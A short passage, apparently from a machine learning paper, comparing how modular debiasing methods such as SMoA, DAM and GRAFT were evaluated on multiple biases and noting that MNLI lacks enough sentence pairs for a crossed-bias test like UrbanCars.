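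Some other modular methods have been tested on data with several biases. DAM and the removable changes to BERT's weights were both tested on hiding gender and age together, but those tests give little evidence about shortcuts on the main task. Partition-and-Debias handled several misleading features at once, but in an image network without adapters.

Liu and colleagues scored SMoA on a separate test set for each bias, and Honda and colleagues did the same with their mixture of output modules. The main tests of GRAFT, inoculation adapters and GRASP each target a single unwanted behaviour or trait, even when it takes several forms. None of these experiments crosses two biases as UrbanCars does, so they can't rule out that a method suppresses one shortcut by strengthening another.

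Building a comparable test for SMoA would require new sentences, because MNLI has so few pairs with complete word overlap and no entailment. Even fewer would also have a hypothesis that points to the wrong label.
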